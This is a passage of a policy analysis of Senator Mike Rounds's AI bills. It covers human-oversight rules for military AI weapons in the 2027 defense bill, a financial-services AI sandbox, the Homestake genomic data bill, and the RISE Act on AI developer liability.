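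The committee also added the incident repository and the duty to preserve "ultimate human responsibility". That duty came from Mark Kelly, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Kelly, who cosponsored Rounds's AGI bill, had introduced a separate bill on June 4, and the Arms Control Association found substantial portions of it in the committee text.

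Rounds's role is harder to establish. His office lists a codified weapons review with testing standards and an incident repository, a fair description of section 1647, among items he only "supported". But it lists AI "governance rules" among his major victories and says they require human judgment "when appropriate, without slowing down our warfighters". The office gives no section numbers, so these rules could be section 1653 or changes to section 1647.

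The duties in the Reed–Coons bill lack the phrase "when appropriate given system design" and the committee's clause protecting the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis or war. Both additions fit Rounds's description, but they could equally have come from another Republican or from Kelly's bill. Rounds probably had some say over these sections as chairman of the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, but the evidence does not show that he was the main author of the weapons rules.

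### Losing contact with a weapon

Rounds, Reed and Coons all want the military to adopt AI quickly. A summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), says human oversight makes confident adoption possible and is "not a brake on adoption." Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons they cannot trust, and one disastrous failure could set back a program. According to the summary, a manual override would remain until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones.

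The best argument for Rounds's phrase "when appropriate" is that an enemy can easily defeat a weapon that always needs a human link by jamming that link. Jamming is common in modern war, and a drone that stops working whenever it loses contact may be useless where the military needs it most.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed a stricter limit. His *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar uncrewed weapons that lose communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The imaginary drone could finish an attack on a launcher that its operator had picked, but could not look for another. This would reduce military effectiveness to some extent, and it would settle a question that the committee text leaves largely to the weapon's designers.

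The Reed–Coons bill would have given Congress a say when the Pentagon wanted to exempt a weapon without continuous monitoring. The committee may have had a legal reason to drop that arrangement, since the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law. Requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress and wait would avoid that problem.

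A bipartisan House bill that focuses on targeting errors would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI for five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). These checks would be a heavy burden in a campaign as large as the one against Iran, but with 13,000 targets, even a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 mistakes. The bill's general rule is looser, since "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" would satisfy it, and missile defense would be exempt.

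### Surveillance and nuclear targeting

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, but the text is much weaker. It exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law", so it may add little to existing limits. Section 1647 also applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, so on a literal reading, ordinary surveillance software could fall outside the ban.

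Critics have a good case for a more specific limit on using AI to profile people. The government can lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI can combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, which once would have taken an impractical number of analysts. Gillibrand's bill addresses this by defining "pattern-of-life analysis", the use of data to map someone's habits and associations, and by classifying domestic analysis of individuals as a high-consequence use that needs senior approval.

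The Reed–Coons warrant rule requires probable cause of a crime, which suits criminal investigations better than tasks such as protecting a base from foreign spies. The exception for lawful activities might solve that problem, but it would also weaken the rule.

On nuclear weapons, the critics worry that AI could shape a decision even if a person formally makes it. A president with minutes to respond might rely on a target list that no one has time to check. The Arms Control Association says Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting and notes that the committee text omits one. Section 3 of Gillibrand's bill would instead require written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, after testing and legal review, and normally 15 days' notice to Congress before first use.

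That seems a reasonable compromise. Much nuclear planning happens in peacetime, when people have time to check the results and software might catch their mistakes. The committee text is much less strict about AI that helps choose targets than about AI that decides to launch, although a bad target list could also be catastrophic.

### Statute or directive

Opponents of statutory rules can point out that Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgment and senior review, and that the Pentagon can revise a directive as it learns from combat without waiting for Congress to change a law. Two senior reviews may make sense for a large missile program but could delay cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo reflects the same preference for speed.

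But a secretary who can improve a directive can also weaken it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Those disagreements give lawmakers more reason to want rules the department cannot change alone. The committee tried to meet both concerns by calling section 1647 "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but it set no end date and did not say who would decide when that had happened.

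The dispute over rigid rules also depends on whether the Pentagon has enough people to apply them. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, just as section 1647 would make it responsible for every covered system. With so few staff, the office could delay weapons or approve them after shallow tests. The director could delegate the work, but the bill does not require the designee to be independent of the service buying the weapon. Congress can reject the cut, which would probably improve safety more than many of the bill's finer distinctions.

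The committee could also have attached a financial penalty to Section 1647. Section 1629 would withhold 15 percent of the money for one Pentagon AI program until officials brief Congress on it, but Section 1647 has no comparable penalty if the Pentagon neglects its reviews or tests.

### The bill's progress

The committee sent S. 4784 to the full Senate on June 15. On July 14, a procedural motion to advance it failed, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes such motions usually need. The House then passed its own version 216 to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

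On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the full Senate had passed a version or that the two chambers had agreed on a compromise.

The AI rules could still become law without a separate Senate vote on S. 4784, because negotiators can work from committee text, as they did for fiscal 2025. The negotiators could also weaken or remove section 1647. If Congress passes no defense bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, S. 4784 will expire and the next Congress will have to start again.

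## Bills outside defense, and the question of developer liability

Rounds's AI bills outside defense deal mainly with medical research and finance. He has some power over financial policy as chair of the Senate Banking Committee's Subcommittee on Securities, Insurance, and Investments. The subcommittee's first hearing under him was on AI in capital and insurance markets, according to his office's *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Securities, Insurance and Investments Subcommittee Hearing*.

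### The August 2024 package

Three months after the Senate roadmap, Rounds released five AI bills, which his office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package* presented as a follow-up to the Insight Forums. One was the shipyard pilot. These were the other four:

| Bill | What it would have done | Other lead senators |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE AI Act | Funded AI in health research and created a central exchange for biomedical data | Heinrich |
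| Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act | Let financial firms test AI products with some rules relaxed | Heinrich |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act | Created a national AI literacy strategy and media campaign | Kelly |
| Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act | Made financial regulators report to Congress on how they use and oversee AI, and on gaps in their knowledge | Heinrich, Schumer and Young |

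The GUIDE AI Act was the most expensive of these bills. According to Mintz, it would have given the National Institutes of Health $400 million in fiscal 2025 to bring AI into health research. Another $50 million would have paid for standards on using clinical and administrative data. The National Library of Medicine would have run the exchange.

Rounds wanted to attach all four civilian bills to the NDAA, but by late August only the financial transparency bill had been cleared as an amendment, his spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Biomedical data center, financial services reporting included in Rounds' AI bill package*. All four expired as separate bills when that Congress ended in January 2025.

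Rounds reintroduced the financial testing bill on July 29, 2025, as S. 2528, with Heinrich, North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, led a companion bill. In September 2026, S. 2528 was still in the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*.

### How the financial sandbox would work

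A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision with some rules temporarily relaxed. The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to each run one. Any firm that one of these agencies regulates, such as a bank, credit union, broker or investment adviser, could apply to test a financial product that makes substantial use of AI. The bill excludes the business of insurance.

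Suppose an online lender wants an AI model to decide who gets a loan, using thousands of details about each applicant. A federal rule called Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is hard to do with such a model. The lender could ask the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to waive or modify the rule. It would have to propose an alternative, perhaps regular outside audits for discrimination, and explain why the alternative was essential and how it would manage the risks.

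The lender would also have to show that its project:

- serves the public interest, improves access to financial products or promotes consumer protection;
- improves efficiency, innovation, competitiveness, security or compliance;
- poses no systemic risk to the financial system and no risk to national security;
- is consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

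A project has to meet only one of the alternatives in the first item, so one that made loans easier to get could pass without improving consumer protection. The lender would also submit a business plan, an estimate of the economic impact, an end date and limits on the project's size and growth.

The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120 if needed. It would have to approve any application that more likely than not met the standards, though it could add conditions. If it had not decided by the end of the extension, the application would count as approved.

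Approval would relax only the regulation the lender had named. The regulator could enforce that rule only in the way the alternative plan set out, but could still act against fraud and unsafe practices. If the rule belonged to a different agency, both agencies would have to agree. Laws passed by Congress would still apply, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons, so this lender might gain less than it hoped.

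Each test would run for at least a year, and could run longer if the regulator allowed it. The bill sets no maximum length and requires agencies to create a procedure for extensions.

A regulator that refused an application would have to explain why in writing and wait 30 days before taking any enforcement action over the project. The firm could amend and resubmit its application, but no more than two resubmissions could closely resemble the original. The regulator could also ask a federal court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger or threatened financial markets, deposit insurance funds or national security. But the power to seek a court order appears in the part of the bill on denials, so a firm might argue that it does not cover approved projects.

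### The consumer-protection objection

Automatic approval is the bill's weakest point. An understaffed agency could let a product reach customers without assessing it, presumably with only the limits the firm itself proposed. The bill does not require firms to tell customers that they are part of a test. The agencies' annual reports to Congress would have to leave out firms' names, making it hard for outsiders to connect complaints with particular tests.

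Supporters reply that regulators need to see AI products in use before they can write good rules for them. Heinrich wanted guardrails "informed by real-life use cases", and Kim said the bill "puts critical parameters in place to look after the public interest", according to a press release that the political blog Dakota War College reposted as *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*. Rounds said that a "safe space for experimentation" would help regulators learn without "applying outdated rules that don't fit today's technology", according to Mintz (2025). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024) noted that the idea behind the earlier version had precedents in the states.

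This is a good argument for sandboxes, since a regulator can catch a problem in a small test before it affects millions of people. It does not justify automatic approval. Firms may fear that a hostile regulator would ignore their applications, but Congress could let them ask a court to order a decision. That would end the delay without putting an unexamined product on the market.

### Biological data and the Homestake AI Act

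In 2026 Rounds returned to the idea behind the GUIDE AI Act, that AI needs better biological data. In June he cosponsored Young's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have the Energy Department create a central resource for this data. On July 15 he and Heinrich introduced the Homestake AI Act, S. 4991, which went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

The Homestake bill is the first from their American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science 10 times faster by 2030. His office's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases* says that the Gila monster inspired the bill. A hormone in this desert lizard's venom slows its digestion so that it can survive on a few meals a year, and the hormone's discovery helped lead to the diabetes drug Ozempic. Rounds hopes that other species from extreme environments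 hold clues to treating Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer.

Under the *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Energy Department would collect animals, plants, fungi and microbes from at least five unusual places, sequence their genomes, and put the results in a database for people in the United States. Collection would stop five years after the bill became law. At least one site would have to be a mine or former mine deeper than 4,500 feet with an underground science facility. The Sanford Underground Research Facility, in the old Homestake gold mine in Lead, South Dakota, fits that description. The facility's director said he was excited that it might play a role.

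Apart from its title, the bill mentions AI only in a list of industries that the department could work with. Its contribution to AI would be the data. Josh New of SeedAI, which supports the bill, pointed out that the protein-structure model AlphaFold depended on a dataset that took researchers decades to build.

The American Science Acceleration Project's stated goal is faster science, not defense. The Homestake bill has a stronger link to national security. It would require the department to prevent adversary nations "or foreign persons" from obtaining the data, as far as practicable, and would bar physical samples from leaving the country. Microsoft and the Special Competitive Studies Project Action Program, which support the bill, also said it would strengthen national security. When Rounds announced the bill, he talked about curing diseases.

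The ban on sharing with foreign persons seems too broad, because the bill would also set up a working group to coordinate genomic research with Japan, the European Union, the United Kingdom and other allies, whose scientists are foreign persons.

Rounds has introduced at least one civilian AI bill with a more direct link to national security. His *Press Releases* page lists a 2025 bill with Mark Warner against smuggling American AI chips and one with Heinrich to speed up the use of AI medical devices for Medicare patients.

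### The RISE Act

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, on June 12, 2025. Neither Rounds nor any other senator had cosponsored it as of April 2026, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* would protect AI developers from some lawsuits in return for openness (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill applies when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses AI in work for a client. If an AI tool recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug and a doctor prescribed it, the injured patient could not sue the developer, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions.

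Before releasing the tool, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the model's training data sources, testing, performance and limits. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear information about known failures and suitable uses.

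The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. Missing that deadline would end the protection only if the failure to update later caused harm. Where the immunity applied, it would override claims under state law.

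In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Lummis's office argued that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. Lummis said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

A malpractice claim generally requires proof that the doctor was careless. If the doctor had good reason to trust the tool, and the developer was careless but not reckless, the bill could leave the patient unable to recover damages from either. It would also give the developer, who is best able to fix the flaw, one less reason to find it early.

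Other critics wanted the bill to require more openness. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat (2025). But he worried that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that firms might redact too much. The first concern is the most serious, because a company with something alarming to hide might prefer the risk of lawsuits.

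By April 2026, the Senate had only referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. Some Democrats want to increase developers' liability instead. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

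Lummis's RISE Act limits lawsuits against developers, while Rounds's sandbox relaxes regulators' rules for financial firms. A financial adviser who uses AI could fall under both. The sandbox might exempt the adviser's firm from an SEC rule for the length of a test, but it would not protect the firm from client lawsuits. The RISE Act would leave the adviser's own duties unchanged and protect the model's developer, without an end date or a regulator's approval. It would also require much more public disclosure than the sandbox does.

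### Rounds on liability, state laws and the 2026 talks

In announcing his own AI bills, Rounds has not taken a position on when people should be able to sue AI developers. The 2024 roadmap he helped write asked committees to consider whether developers and users needed clearer standards of accountability for harm, but did not propose any. Rounds is not listed as a cosponsor of the RISE Act, but that does not show that he opposes it.

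Rounds has said more about regulators. In 2023 he objected that a proposed SEC rule on investment firms' use of new technology went too far, according to SDPB's *Rounds raises red flag about 'broad' proposed SEC rule* (2023). In 2025 he said that a financial rule, probably the same one, "would have slowed innovation and raised compliance costs and blocked out smaller players", MeriTalk reported.

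Rounds favors a national AI policy rather than separate state laws. He told Axios in June 2025 that states were acting because it was so hard to get anything through Congress. But he said AI's long-term development "will require that we have a consistent policy throughout the United States" (*Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025). Republicans were then debating a budget provision that would have made broadband grants conditional on states not regulating AI for 10 years.

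A week later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025), South Dakota's attorney general, Marty Jackley, thanked Rounds and Thune for opposing it. Rounds could, without contradiction, want one national policy and reject a ban on state rules that put nothing in their place, but his vote reveals little about his reasons because nearly every senator voted the same way. In his remark to Axios, he also didn't specify which state laws he would override or what federal rules he would accept instead.

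The Senate's 2026 talks on a general AI bill raised both issues again. Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the negotiations, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether injured people could sue a company that failed in its duty.

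By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Rounds was not one of the three negotiators and has made no known statement on the draft's duty of care or the power to block models.
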